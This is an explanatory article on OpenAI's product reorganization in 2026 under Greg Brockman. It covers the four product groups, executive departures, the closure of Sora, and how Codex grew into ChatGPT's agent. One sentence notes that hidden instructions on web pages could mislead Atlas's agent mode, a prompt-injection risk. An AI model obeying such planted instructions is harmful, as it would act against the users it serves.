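# OpenAI's product leadership under Greg Brockman: Thibault Sottiaux, Nick Turley and Ashley Alexander

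## OpenAI's products and the people who ran them before May 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, put its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, in charge of all its products on 15 May 2026. He split the work into four groups. According to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an agentic future*, which relays reporting by Wired, Thibault Sottiaux got the central group, which is to combine several existing applications into one, and Nick Turley moved from ChatGPT to products for companies. Ashley Alexander took products for consumers, and Vijaye Raji took infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth. These people decide much of what ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users see and what businesses get when they pay for OpenAI's models. Earlier that spring, OpenAI had closed one well-known product and had lost or moved several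 of the executives who ran the others.

### The products

ChatGPT answers questions, drafts text and holds conversations, on the web or in an app. OpenAI (2026) reported that by the end of March 2026 more than 900 million people used it at least once a week and over 50 million subscribed. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard. In mid-2025, more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to the United Nations University's summary of the study, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The study covered only consumer plans, so the share for ChatGPT as a whole, including accounts that employers pay for, is probably lower.

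Developers use OpenAI's models through its API (application programming interface). A software company's program sends text to a model and receives text back, and the program's users may never open ChatGPT. OpenAI charges by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. For one small coding model from May 2025, it charged $1.50 per million tokens sent to the model and $6 per million tokens the model produced. By March 2026, the API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

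The other two products depend on the idea of an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question. In OpenAI's example of a dinner party, an ordinary chatbot can list the ingredients in a recipe, while an agent can find a grocery store, put the ingredients in a cart and order them.

Codex is OpenAI's agent for programmers. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes the first version. A programmer describes a job, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and Codex starts work in an isolated computing environment with a copy of the project's code. It reads and edits files and runs tests, usually for one to 30 minutes. It then presents the changed code with logs of the commands and test results, which the programmer reviews before deciding whether to use the code. OpenAI first offered this in May 2025 to business customers and to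 individuals on its most expensive plan. A month earlier, it had released a version that runs in a programmer's own command-line window.

OpenAI released a desktop application for Codex in February 2026. *Introducing the Codex app* presents it as a place to direct several agents at once, on jobs that can last hours, days or weeks. The app was also easier to use than earlier versions of Codex, and *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that this could help it reach more people. By the end of March, Codex had over 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier. That was still only about one for every 450 ChatGPT users, yet OpenAI made much of the 2026 change to its product organization for the sake of Codex.

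Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI released it for Mac computers in October 2025, to free and paying users, and has since retired it. Users could ask ChatGPT about a web page without copying anything, and could allow it to remember pages from earlier visits. Subscribers to some paid plans could also switch on an "agent mode", in which ChatGPT opened tabs and clicked through websites for them. OpenAI warned in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that this mode might make mistakes on complex work and that hidden instructions on a web page could mislead it.

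### The applications organization under Fidji Simo

Fidji Simo ran all this before Brockman. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2025) published on 7 May 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a company founded as a research lab had also become a product company and an infrastructure company, and that each of these could be a large firm of its own. He therefore created the post of CEO of Applications, reporting to him, and gave it to Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and already a member of OpenAI's board. Fortune (2025) described the new division as covering all of OpenAI's products and business operations. Altman kept direct control of research, computing power and safety.

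Simo joined OpenAI in August 2025 after a decade at Facebook, where she last ran the main app (Paoli, 2025, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products*). According to *The Verge*'s newsletter of that month, *The power shift inside OpenAI*, most of the company's roughly 3,000 employees were expected to come under her. Her direct reports would include Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, and Srinivas Narayanan, who led software engineering. Altman told the newsletter's writer that he could not run four companies and that it was an open question whether he could run one. In the same account, Brockman reported to Altman and was responsible for expanding the company's computing capacity, not for its products.

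Within weeks OpenAI rearranged the level below Simo. On 2 September 2025 it announced that it would buy Statsig, whose software lets companies test product changes on groups of users, and that Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, would become chief technology officer of Applications. He would lead product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex and report to Simo, according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025). The same day, Weil stepped down as chief product officer to start OpenAI for Science, a team that was to build tools for scientific research, and Narayanan became chief technology officer of "B2B applications", the products for startups, large companies and governments. Neowin's *OpenAI acquires Statsig, introduces new leadership changes* carries both men's announcements. Narayanan reported to Lightcap, and Weil moved into the research division,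 according to Dataconomy.

Turley ran ChatGPT and Sottiaux ran Codex. Alexander had joined from Instagram in August 2025 as vice president of product for health. Bill Peebles ran Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which had a consumer app. The organization was less unified than Simo's title implied, because the Sora and science groups made products for the public but belonged to the research side of the company, which Altman oversaw.

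Her title changed from CEO of Applications to CEO of AGI deployment in the spring of 2026. Press reports still used the old title in mid-March, and she had the new one by 3 April. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be a system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and OpenAI exists to build it. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) linked the new title to the company's growing attention to AGI and robotics and to its plan to put more of its abilities into a single application. Her job seems to have stayed much the same, because she handed over both the product and business teams when she went on leave on 3 April.

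### From side quests to the closure of Sora

OpenAI was already under pressure to do fewer things in 2025. Early that December Altman declared a "code red", an internal alarm over competition, and a week later Fortune (2025) quoted Lightcap as expecting it to make the company "focus". OpenAI had expanded in several directions that year, releasing the Sora app, Atlas and shopping features in ChatGPT and taking on a hardware project with the designer Jony Ive. Altman likened the approach to betting on a series of startups inside one company.

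In mid-March 2026 Simo told a company-wide meeting that this had to stop. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, using the video-game term for optional tasks outside the main story. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) relays this account from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. Altman and Mark Chen, the head of research, were reviewing the other projects to decide which to scale back, and staff would hear the results over the following weeks.

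Current and former employees described problems with the old approach to the Journal. Managers moved computing power from one team to another at short notice. The strategy and the organization chart were at times hard to follow, and the usual example was Sora's place under research. Agent mode had lost most of its users because people did not know what it was for. According to the Journal, competition from Anthropic forced the decision. Anthropic had made far fewer products and had stayed out of audio, images and video, and it was winning business customers with its coding agent, Claude Code, and a related agent for office work, Cowork. Simo called this a "wake-up call".

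Evans (2026), a technology analyst, questioned the announcement in "OpenAI re-re-refocuses", arguing that the side projects had been attempts to find something more durable than a model that competitors can match. On that view, closing them frees people and computers but leaves OpenAI's competitive advantage as unclear as before. By OpenAI's own figures, business customers brought in more than 40% of revenue at the end of March, and the company expected them to match consumers by the end of the year. Together with the growth of Codex, these figures are good evidence of demand, but they are weak evidence of how long customers will stay if a rival's agent is better.

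Within days, according to reports on 20 March, OpenAI also decided to merge ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into one desktop application, which it calls a super app. Simo had written to staff that spreading work over too many apps had slowed the company down. Anthropic already offered its chatbot and both of its agents in a single desktop program, so the plan was partly an attempt to catch up. The Decoder reported that Brockman would lead the overhaul for the time being and Simo would handle the distribution of the finished product. Brockman's move into products therefore began about two weeks before Simo's leave.

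Sora was the first major product to be cut. OpenAI had shown the original model in early 2024 and released the app in September 2025, with a feed of short videos that users could insert themselves into. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had and led Apple's App Store for a time. By January 2026 downloads had dropped 45%, according to TechCrunch figures cited in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). In mid-March OpenAI still reportedly planned to move video generation into ChatGPT, but on 24 March Altman told staff that the app would close.

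OpenAI explained the closure in a statement to Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026), saying that demand for computing power was growing and that the company was focusing. The Sora researchers would continue studying how to simulate the physical world, for use in robotics. The Information reported that employees had complained about the app's drain on computing resources. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reports that the app cost roughly $1 million a day and had fewer than 500,000 users, down from a peak of about a million. If both figures hold, OpenAI was spending at least $2 a day on each remaining user, which was a lot for a standalone video app when every lab was short of chips.

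The closure also ended an agreement with Disney, which had licensed more than 200 of its characters for Sora videos and had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the last day of the app and website and 24 September as the end of the API.

At the 24 March meeting, Altman also gave up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising money and building data centers. Chen took over safety and Brockman took over security. This undid part of the May 2025 division of responsibilities, which had left safety with Altman, and gave Brockman his second new duty in a week.

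### The changes of April 2026

On Friday 3 April Simo told staff that she was going on medical leave for several weeks. She had a chronic neuroimmune condition, had suffered a relapse shortly before she started at OpenAI, and had put off tests and treatment since then to keep working. Field (2026) printed her memo in full in *OpenAI's AGI boss is taking a leave of absence*. Brockman would run products while she was away, including the super app. Friar, the strategy chief Jason Kwon and the revenue chief Denise Dresser would share the business side. Simo wrote of coming back soon, but she gave up the full-time post in July.

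The same memo moved Lightcap from chief operating officer to "special projects", reporting to Altman. His main project would be a planned joint venture with private equity firms. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* reports that the venture was valued at $10 billion before new investment. Private equity firms own many companies, so a deal with one firm could bring OpenAI's software into all the companies it owns. Lightcap stayed only until the summer; Fortune (2026) covered his departure in August. Dresser, a former chief executive of the messaging company Slack, took on most of his old work while keeping her own job. Kwon took over work with governments. Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, stepped down to recover from cancer, and Gary Briggs, who had once held the same post at Meta, filled in.

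An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Verge* that the company had a strong leadership team and could carry on with "continuity and momentum". Two weeks later, on Friday 17 April, three more executives, Weil, Peebles and Narayanan, announced their resignations.

Two of the three departures were clearly connected to the March decision. Peebles had lost his product. Quartz (2026) reported that in his farewell he credited Sora with setting off investment in AI video across the industry, and argued that this kind of research needs protection from a company's main product priorities. Simo had told staff nearly the opposite a month earlier. OpenAI was also breaking up Weil's team, a change it described as folding the science work into the groups that develop models, products and infrastructure. The team had released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, the day before Weil left. Prism,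 its research tool for scientists, went to the Codex team, so Sottiaux's area was growing a month before his promotion.

Narayanan's resignation fits less well with The Next Web's account, which treats all three departures as a result of ending the side quests. He was the technical head of OpenAI's business applications, and OpenAI had just made the business market a priority. He had helped to release ChatGPT and the API, and had built up an engineering team that had about 40 people when he started. He said he was leaving to spend time with his family, and nothing in the reporting contradicts him.

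By the end of April, OpenAI had decided to combine its agents in a super app but had not settled who would build it. Over the previous year it had put agents in at least five places: agent mode in ChatGPT, agent mode in Atlas, and Codex inside ChatGPT, on the command line and in its own desktop app. "Users do not want disconnected tools," OpenAI had written in its funding announcement of 31 March. But ChatGPT and Codex still had separate heads, and the executive who had ordered the merger was on leave. Dresser was doing two jobs, marketing had a temporary chief, and business applications no longer had the engineer who had led them. Brockman was in charge of security, the super app and every other product, on the understanding that Simo would take the products back after returning.

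## The reorganization of 15 May 2026 and its four product groups

Six weeks after Brockman took over OpenAI's products as a stand-in for Simo, the company officially gave him the job. He announced the change to staff on Friday 15 May, in a memo that reporters at Wired and The Verge saw.

### The memo

The quoted passages are mostly about agents. The Verge's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026) reports that Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "invest in a single agentic platform" and merge ChatGPT and Codex into "one unified agentic experience for all". In the passage that Wired quoted and The Decoder reproduced, he explained that the company was consolidating its product work "to execute with maximum focus toward the agentic future" and to win both consumers and companies. His overall aim was to "bring agents to ChatGPT scale", according to AIChief's *OpenAI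 Reshuffles Leaders to Conquer AI Agent Race*, a summary of The Verge's report.

Brockman presumably meant "platform" to refer to the software underneath the applications, which lets a model use tools, keep track of a long job and get permission before doing something risky. The "experience" is what the user sees. OpenAI had been building agents separately for ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. With one platform, engineers have to build an agent's ability to handle spreadsheets only once, and ChatGPT users, programmers who use Codex and developers who use the API can all use it.

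Codex still had only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. An agent tends to need more computing power per request than a chatbot because it calls the model again after each step, and OpenAI was already short of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* quotes Brockman as saying on a podcast that the company did not have enough "for even a personal assistant and the Codex line". Merging the products saves engineers from building the same thing twice, but it does little to reduce the computing power each task needs. The shortage was therefore likely to remain an obstacle to the memo's main aim.

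The Next Web argued that the old structure had made ChatGPT, Codex and the API compete for computing power, engineers and management's attention. A single head for all three can at least settle such disputes. According to the same report, the merger would happen in stages, with Codex first taking on office work besides programming and ChatGPT and Atlas joining it later. OpenAI gave no launch date.

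Separately from the memo, OpenAI told TechCrunch that Simo had worked with Brockman on the changes and would return, but gave no date. The Decoder connected the simpler product lineup with a possible IPO, and AIChief mentioned investors' demands for higher profits. Both explanations are plausible, but neither appears in the two outlets' quotes from Brockman.

### Brockman's background and his new authority

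Brockman has spent most of his career in engineering. He grew up in North Dakota, taught himself to program after high school and studied at Harvard and then MIT. In 2010 he dropped out to join Stripe, a startup whose software lets websites take card payments, and later became its chief technology officer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that the Stripe team connected its system to the credit card networks in a 24-hour sprint, though the work was supposed to take nine months.

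He also said that the task at both companies was to understand a complicated field and then offer it to others through a simple interface. Stripe did this for payments with an API, so one of the three products he was now merging resembled the one he had worked on a decade earlier.

Brockman left Stripe in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI, where he again served as chief technology officer. OpenAI created the post of president for him in May 2022, when he was working on training its flagship models (OpenAI, 2022). The board fired Altman in November 2023 and Brockman immediately resigned in protest, but both soon returned. Hayden Field, who covers OpenAI for The Verge, said in *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* that this episode showed Altman whom he could trust and made him more willing to give Brockman more power later.

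Reports differ slightly on how much power Brockman gained on 15 May. AIChief wrote that OpenAI had expanded his role to include the company's "scaling" arm. The Next Web wrote that he kept his existing responsibility for infrastructure, including the data center program Stargate. Both probably refer to much the same work, since Brockman had been in charge of expanding computing capacity since at least August 2025. If so, only his permanent control of products and the four groups beneath him were new.

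Brockman's authority did not yet cover the whole commercial side of the company. Kwon, Friar and Dresser had taken over business operations when Simo went on leave, and the reports on the May changes do not suggest that they gave up that role. Dresser's sales staff would still sell what Brockman's groups built. His responsibilities grew again over the summer, as other executives left.

### The four groups

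Press reports called the four divisions "pillars". The table combines the accounts of AIChief, The Next Web and The Decoder.

| Product group | Head | Previous post | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core product and platform | Thibault Sottiaux | Head of Codex | ChatGPT, Codex, the API and the planned super app |
| Enterprise products, or "critical enterprise industries" | Nick Turley | Head of ChatGPT | Products for companies, with an emphasis on critical industries |
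| Consumer products | Ashley Alexander | Vice president for health products | Health, shopping and personal finance |
| Core infrastructure, ads, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | Chief technology officer of Applications | Systems and services that the other groups share, and advertising |

ChatGPT, by far OpenAI's largest consumer product, went to the core group rather than the consumer group. Turley handed it over, and Alexander received a set of things that people use it for. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users*, described Sottiaux's job as running the core product platform for consumers, businesses and developers. That covers everyone who uses OpenAI's products, including Turley's and Alexander's customers.

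This makes the enterprise and consumer groups depend on the core group. If Alexander wants ChatGPT to compare prices in a new way, the feature has to work inside an application that Sottiaux runs. If Turley promises a bank that its staff can connect ChatGPT to an internal database, the connection probably has to run on Sottiaux's platform.

Many software companies work this way, with a central team that builds the common parts once and other teams that adapt them to particular customers. This avoids duplication, which Simo had complained about in OpenAI's many apps. The usual drawback is a queue of requests, because every market team wants its own built first. At OpenAI, the lowest-level executive with authority over all the groups in that queue is Brockman, who is also responsible for the data centers.

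Before the reorganization, Turley was responsible for ChatGPT and Sottiaux for Codex. Each could improve his product without waiting for the other, but nobody below Simo was responsible for making the two work together. The May changes also filled the gap that Narayanan and Lightcap had left on the business side.

### Vijaye Raji's group

Raji's group has the longest name and the least visible products. Raji's former company, Statsig, specialized in controlled tests. In such a test, a company might show a new button to one randomly chosen group of users and the old one to another, then compare how many people in each group finish a task or come back the following week. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between large groups is probably due to the button.

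This background suits most of the new job. Data scientists design tests of this kind and interpret the results. A growth team usually runs many such tests to bring in new users and keep existing ones. Advertising depends on similar measurements, since a company needs to know whether an ad earns money and whether it drives people away.

The meaning of "core infrastructure" is less clear. Brockman kept the data centers, so it probably means the software that every product relies on, such as the systems for accounts, storage and keeping the service running.

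Raji may also have lost responsibilities in May. As chief technology officer of Applications, he had led product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, which now belonged to the core group. It is unclear from the reports whether the engineers moved to Sottiaux or stayed with Raji and worked on Sottiaux's products. If they moved, Raji's job would be much smaller and Sottiaux's much larger, because Sottiaux would control both ChatGPT's plans and the people who carry them out. If they stayed, Sottiaux would have to negotiate with Raji over staff as well as shared systems.

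Ads in ChatGPT would also depend on two groups: Raji's, which has to make money from them, and Sottiaux's, which runs the application. The groups could easily disagree, since an ad that brings in money may also make the product less pleasant to use.

### Conflicting accounts

Press reports differ on Turley's new role. The Decoder, citing Wired, reported that he was moving to the enterprise division. The Verge, according to AIChief, called his area "Critical Enterprise Industries", and The Next Web combined the two into enterprise products and critical industries. A head of enterprise products would normally be responsible for the version of ChatGPT that any company can buy, while a head of critical enterprise industries might work only on a few demanding sectors, such as hospitals, banks or power companies, and leave the general version to someone else.

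In June, Nolan described Turley as leading "enterprise industries" and listed business customers among those Sottiaux's platform serves, which supports the narrower reading. The core group would then be largely responsible for the general business version of ChatGPT, and Turley would adapt it to particular sectors. Large companies tend to distrust software marketed as doing everything, as Nolan pointed out, and often prefer tools that fit their existing systems, so there was a clear need for such work. The evidence is still thin. Reporters may have shortened a long title in different ways, and OpenAI may not have settled the exact boundary between the two groups in May.

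It is also unclear which group ChatGPT belongs to. In The Verge's later interview, Field listed the parts of the company under Brockman and put ChatGPT under consumer, with health, commerce and personal finance. Most of the other evidence suggests that it belongs to the core group. Brockman's memo announced the merger of ChatGPT with Codex, and EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences*, citing Wired, described a single team for ChatGPT, Codex and the API. In June, Sottiaux explained to Fortune how ChatGPT would change.

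Field was speaking in conversation about how much Brockman controlled, and it hardly mattered to that point which of his subordinates was responsible for ChatGPT. It seems more likely that Field described the roles loosely than that ChatGPT was transferred to Alexander during the summer, though a transfer is possible.

### An illustration from health care

Health is a useful test of the boundaries between the product groups because individuals, institutions and software developers all use OpenAI's models for it. The following cases are invented, and the division of work in them is inferred from the groups' reported scopes.

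Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT why her blood test shows low ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Sottiaux's group would be responsible for the application, including her account, the upload of the laboratory report and the conversation. Alexander's group would plausibly decide how ChatGPT handles the medical side, such as how to explain a normal range, whether to compare the result with last year's and when to tell her to see a doctor. Raji's group would keep the shared systems running and measure whether people found the feature useful.

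If her hospital bought ChatGPT for its doctors and nurses, Dresser's staff would negotiate the contract. Turley's group would work out what a hospital needs beyond an ordinary company's requirements, such as strict limits on who can open a patient's file, a log of every request and a link to the hospital's record system. Sottiaux's group would still supply the application and much of the technology behind the link.

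The staff and the patient might ask almost the same questions, but different data rules apply. In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals and the suppliers that handle records for them, but it generally does not cover an app where a person enters her own results.

Finally, a developer might build an app that uses OpenAI's API to explain blood tests. The developer would be a customer of Sottiaux's core group, but the app would compete with Alexander's health features if sold to patients, and might compete with Turley's if sold to hospitals. The core group would then earn money from a competitor of another OpenAI product group. Companies that sell both a platform and finished products often face this problem, and the new structure leaves Brockman to manage it.

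The work of the enterprise and consumer groups would overlap most directly if the patient wanted to send ChatGPT's summary of her results to her doctor, who would open it in the hospital's account. Alexander's group would have to decide what may leave the patient's personal account, and Turley's group would have to decide what the hospital's account may accept. Both would need Sottiaux's group to build the connection.

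Sottiaux told Fortune that he saw no hard divide between personal and business use. In both, he said, the job was to connect the right context and tools and then take actions with as little risk as possible (Nolan). That is a good argument for building the system once, but it does not settle whose records count as the right context or which actions are too risky, and the answers would differ between a patient at home and a nurse on a ward. Field similarly predicted "natural tension" under Brockman because consumer, enterprise, health and finance teams handle data so differently (The Verge).

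### What the reports leave out

The reports on the reorganization give no budget or headcount for any of the four groups, so it is hard to judge how much independence Turley and Alexander have. A group with several hundred engineers could build most of a health product itself and need the core group only for access to the application, while a group made up mainly of product managers would need the core group for nearly everything. The reports also don't include whether the group heads have their own revenue targets, which would show whether Turley or Dresser is accountable for a bad quarter in business sales.

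OpenAI also did not disclose how it would divide computing power. According to Field, every executive at OpenAI has had trouble with this, and the research and product sides both complain of having too little (The Verge). The four groups compete for it with one another and with the researchers who train new models. A fixed share for each group would protect smaller projects in health or finance. If Brockman decides case by case, the fastest-growing product, which was Codex in the spring of 2026, is likely to get priority.

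The groups' relation to the safety teams is also unclear. Since March, Chen had overseen safety from the research side and Brockman had overseen security. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Safety staff therefore seem to have worked outside the four product groups before and after the summer. The accounts of the May changes do not explain who could delay a launch. If a safety researcher found that ChatGPT was misreading blood tests, the decision to hold the feature back might have fallen to Alexander, Sottiaux, Chen or Brockman.

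## Thibault Sottiaux and the core product group

Thibault Sottiaux, whom colleagues call Tibo, built tools for OpenAI's researchers and then worked on a product for programmers before moving to ChatGPT, so until May 2026 nearly everyone who used his work at the company was technical. His new group had to adapt the agent his team had made for programmers to other kinds of work and put it inside an application that hundreds of millions of people already used.

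### From Belgium to OpenAI

In Cerebral Valley's *OpenAI's Codex Lets One Engineer Ship Like a Team of Ten*, an interview from late 2025, Sottiaux said that he wanted to talk to his computer when he was seven, and that the first program he wrote imitated a conversation. He later studied AI at university but says he skipped many of the classes. The Org's *Thibault Sottiaux*, a career profile, lists him as a teaching assistant for Java programming at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. He then worked as a consultant and engineer at N-SIDE, building software that forecast supplies for clinical trials and helped manage energy resources. He also recalls launching a supply chain management startup, but it is unclear how this relates to his job at N-SIDE.

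Sottiaux joined Google in 2015, in a job he says had nothing to do with AI. In April 2018 he moved to DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, which then had around 400 people. DeepMind was famous for systems that mastered difficult games, such as AlphaGo for Go and later AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II. He called this period the lab's "golden days". He says OpenAI ended it by betting on large language models and scaling them up, which undid much of what DeepMind had been building.

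Google responded with Gemini, its own family of language models. Sottiaux led the Gemini human data team for a while, as it grew to hundreds of people before the first models came out. Such teams collect examples and judgments from people, which engineers use to train a model to give better answers. The job was probably the closest he had come to studying what ordinary people want from an assistant, and the team was much larger than the one he would later run at OpenAI.

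He told Cerebral Valley that he left for something "closer to my values, and where the talent density is higher". People at OpenAI struck him as sincere about the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity. He was speaking as an OpenAI manager who was recruiting, so he may not have given all his reasons. He joined in 2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1, its first model that works through a problem at length before answering.

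At first Sottiaux built tools to help researchers work faster. Toward the end of that year he became convinced that the models would keep improving anyway and that the real difficulty was getting them into use safely. He started building prototypes, and some of that work led to Codex.

### How two prototypes became Codex

According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI had already used the name Codex for a 2021 model that powered GitHub Copilot, an early assistant for programmers. Today's Codex is a different product that grew out of two internal projects in early 2025.

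One prototype ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It used fixed rules to choose material that seemed relevant, put all of it into the prompt, and asked OpenAI's o3 model to solve the problem in a single attempt. About 50 employees started using it right after its internal release. The other prototype was an agent that searched for relevant material on its own and worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where mistakes do little harm. It grew to hundreds of users.

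Suppose a shop's website displays the wrong delivery date because of a time-zone setting in another file. The terminal tool might send the model only the files that mention delivery, so the model would never see the setting. An agent could read the delivery code, notice that it used the setting, open that file too, and run the program to check its repair. OpenAI combined the two projects into one team and one agent.

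In May 2025 the team released the cloud version, which it now calls Codex Web. Users could not interrupt it during a job. The product turned out to be "a little bit too high friction", Sottiaux said in OpenAI's public talk *Codex is for Everyone* (2026). Programmers had already set up their own computers the way they liked, and they had to reproduce that setup in OpenAI's cloud. The models also made too many mistakes on long jobs, and users found it hard to correct them and try again. These two problems made each other worse, because an early mistake could waste the rest of the job.

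The team therefore shifted its focus to versions that run on the programmer's own machine. OpenAI had already released one for the command line a month before Codex Web, and it now added an extension for code editors, where most developers write software. One engineer built the extension with many copies of Codex working in the background, and merged more than 30 changes on some days. By late 2025 Sottiaux considered the extension the most successful version of the product.

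At that time the Codex team had about 30 engineers, with researchers and product developers in a single unit. Around 95% of OpenAI's software engineers used Codex, and it reviewed all of the company's code, according to Cerebral Valley. Many teams did not let members turn the reviews off. This is good evidence that Codex was useful on a large, complicated body of code, but weaker evidence about other companies, because OpenAI's engineers work near the people who build the tool and get it free from their employer.

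Codex also grew quickly outside OpenAI. In Every's February 2026 interview, *How OpenAI's Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, Sottiaux said that people had downloaded the desktop app more than a million times in its first week. OpenAI had just advertised Codex rather than ChatGPT during the Super Bowl. Every reported that more than a million people were using Codex each week, five times as many as in January. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* that the number had reached 1.6 million by 4 March. It passed two million by the end of the month.

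Sottiaux gives much of the credit to GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that was more reliable on long tasks. The desktop app, the advertisement and another new coding model all followed within about two months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The cause mattered for the merger with ChatGPT. ChatGPT could benefit from a better model without any change to its design, but if people came because the app made agents easier to direct, OpenAI would need to find an equally suitable design for people who do not program.

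### From code to other work

Programmers were the ones who began using Codex for work other than coding. Sottiaux estimated that software engineers spend only 20% to 30% of the working day writing code. They spend the rest reading bug reports, deciding what to fix first, discussing designs and dealing with outages. An agent needs some of the same information to fix a bug, so the team connected Codex to documents as well as code. Once Codex could read the documents, people asked it to use them for other tasks.

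He told the audience at OpenAI's talk that most tasks in Codex no longer involved coding. Such tasks can also come from programmers, such as an engineer who asks for a summary of ten bug reports, so the claim does not show that most users were no longer programmers. A count of tasks also does not measure how much time or computing power each kind of work takes.

Sottiaux traced his own change of mind to a conversation with Alexander Embiricos, the lead product manager for Codex, shortly before a launch. While they talked, several agents were updating Embiricos's launch plan, gathering user feedback and news from developers, and messaging colleagues on Slack to ask about unfinished work. None of this was programming, and Sottiaux said he had never seen anyone so productive.

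At the talk, Sottiaux demonstrated Codex with a more everyday task. He finds bread in San Francisco outrageously expensive, and had asked Codex to find the city's best loaves and list their prices. After about five minutes, it produced a spreadsheet. He then asked for a web page, and about four minutes later he had a clickable map of bakeries. Codex wrote code to do this, but he never had to look at it. The technical basis for the whole plan is that an agent able to write and run programs can also make spreadsheets, slides and websites, and the user only needs to describe the result.

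By May, Codex had more than 100 plugins that connected it to calendars, documents and other services. Its "computer use" feature let it operate a computer by clicking and typing, and Sottiaux had Codex plan his meals and order the ingredients. A new goal mode let it pursue one objective for hours or even weeks. The results depended heavily on the instructions, and Sottiaux advised users to describe exactly what a finished job would look like so that Codex could check its own work.

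In February Sottiaux told Every that Codex users should be "fairly technical" and preferably able to read code. He said ChatGPT would get something similar at some point, but without asking people to approve terminal commands they did not understand. In a talk OpenAI posted on 14 May, he said, "I don't expect that everyone will want to move to Codex," and added that he still went to ChatGPT for quick answers. The next day Brockman announced that the two products would merge. The statements are compatible, since a merger would bring the agent to ChatGPT's users without requiring them to move to Codex.

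### Why earlier agents had struggled

OpenAI had already tried to sell agents to a wider public. Operator, released in January 2025 to subscribers on the most expensive plan, clicked through websites in a browser running on OpenAI's computers. ChatGPT agent replaced it that July and could also do research and make documents. It later lost most of its users because people did not know what it was for.

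Poor timing probably also played a part. Sottiaux blamed unreliable models for the trouble with Codex Web, and the same weakness would have hurt a browsing agent even more. Programmers can test new code and throw it away if it fails, but someone who lets an agent book a hotel may not discover the wrong date until after paying. If the user has to watch every click to prevent this, booking by hand may be faster.

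By mid-2026 the models had improved, but the confusion over purpose was still a problem for Sottiaux's group. The planned super app described in June reports would also include services from other companies. Sottiaux told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to build "your own personal agent" for both private life and work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. That ambitious goal leaves new users unsure what to ask for, much as agent mode did. Codex had avoided the problem because its users already had bugs to fix.

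### Putting the agent inside ChatGPT

OpenAI made the first large changes on 9 July, eight weeks after the reorganization. It merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, introduced the ChatGPT Work agent for office tasks and retired the Atlas browser, which was less than nine months old. It also released GPT-5.6, a new family of models, that day. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* called the Codex merger confusing.

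According to moon.fm's podcast notes (2026), ChatGPT Work runs on Codex's harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. The model by itself only produces text. The harness sends it the user's request, runs the commands the model writes, such as one to open a file, and returns the results so that the model can choose the next step.

Less than two weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Work and Codex together had 10 million users. This was about five times the number of weekly Codex users in late March, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the new total included people who tried ChatGPT's latest feature and had perhaps never heard of Codex. ChatGPT Work was also available in the desktop app on every plan, so trying it cost nothing extra. The number is good evidence that an agent spreads faster inside ChatGPT than in a separate app. Most people who tried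 agent mode had stopped using it, and it was too early to know whether ChatGPT Work would keep its users.

Two months later, on 10 September, OpenAI offered developers the same technology in a public test version of its Agents API, according to *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian edition of its release notes. Companies building agents into their products can use the Codex harness on OpenAI's servers instead of writing their own. OpenAI restarts failed jobs and condenses the record of a long job so that the model can still work with it. Developers can connect other tools and run the agent in either OpenAI's sandbox or their own.

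Within four months, Codex, the workplace side of ChatGPT and part of the API were using the same agent software, which was fast progress toward the single platform in Brockman's memo. The single experience took longer, and ChatGPT users still had to choose between Chat and Work modes.

In an interview with Lenny's Podcast, recorded hours after OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, Sottiaux said that users liked what Work could do but often preferred Chat because it was faster and more convenient. He said OpenAI would therefore merge the two. Dong Jing (董) published an AI-assisted Chinese translation of the interview, *“重置之神”Tibo：我们又进入了“新AI时代”*.

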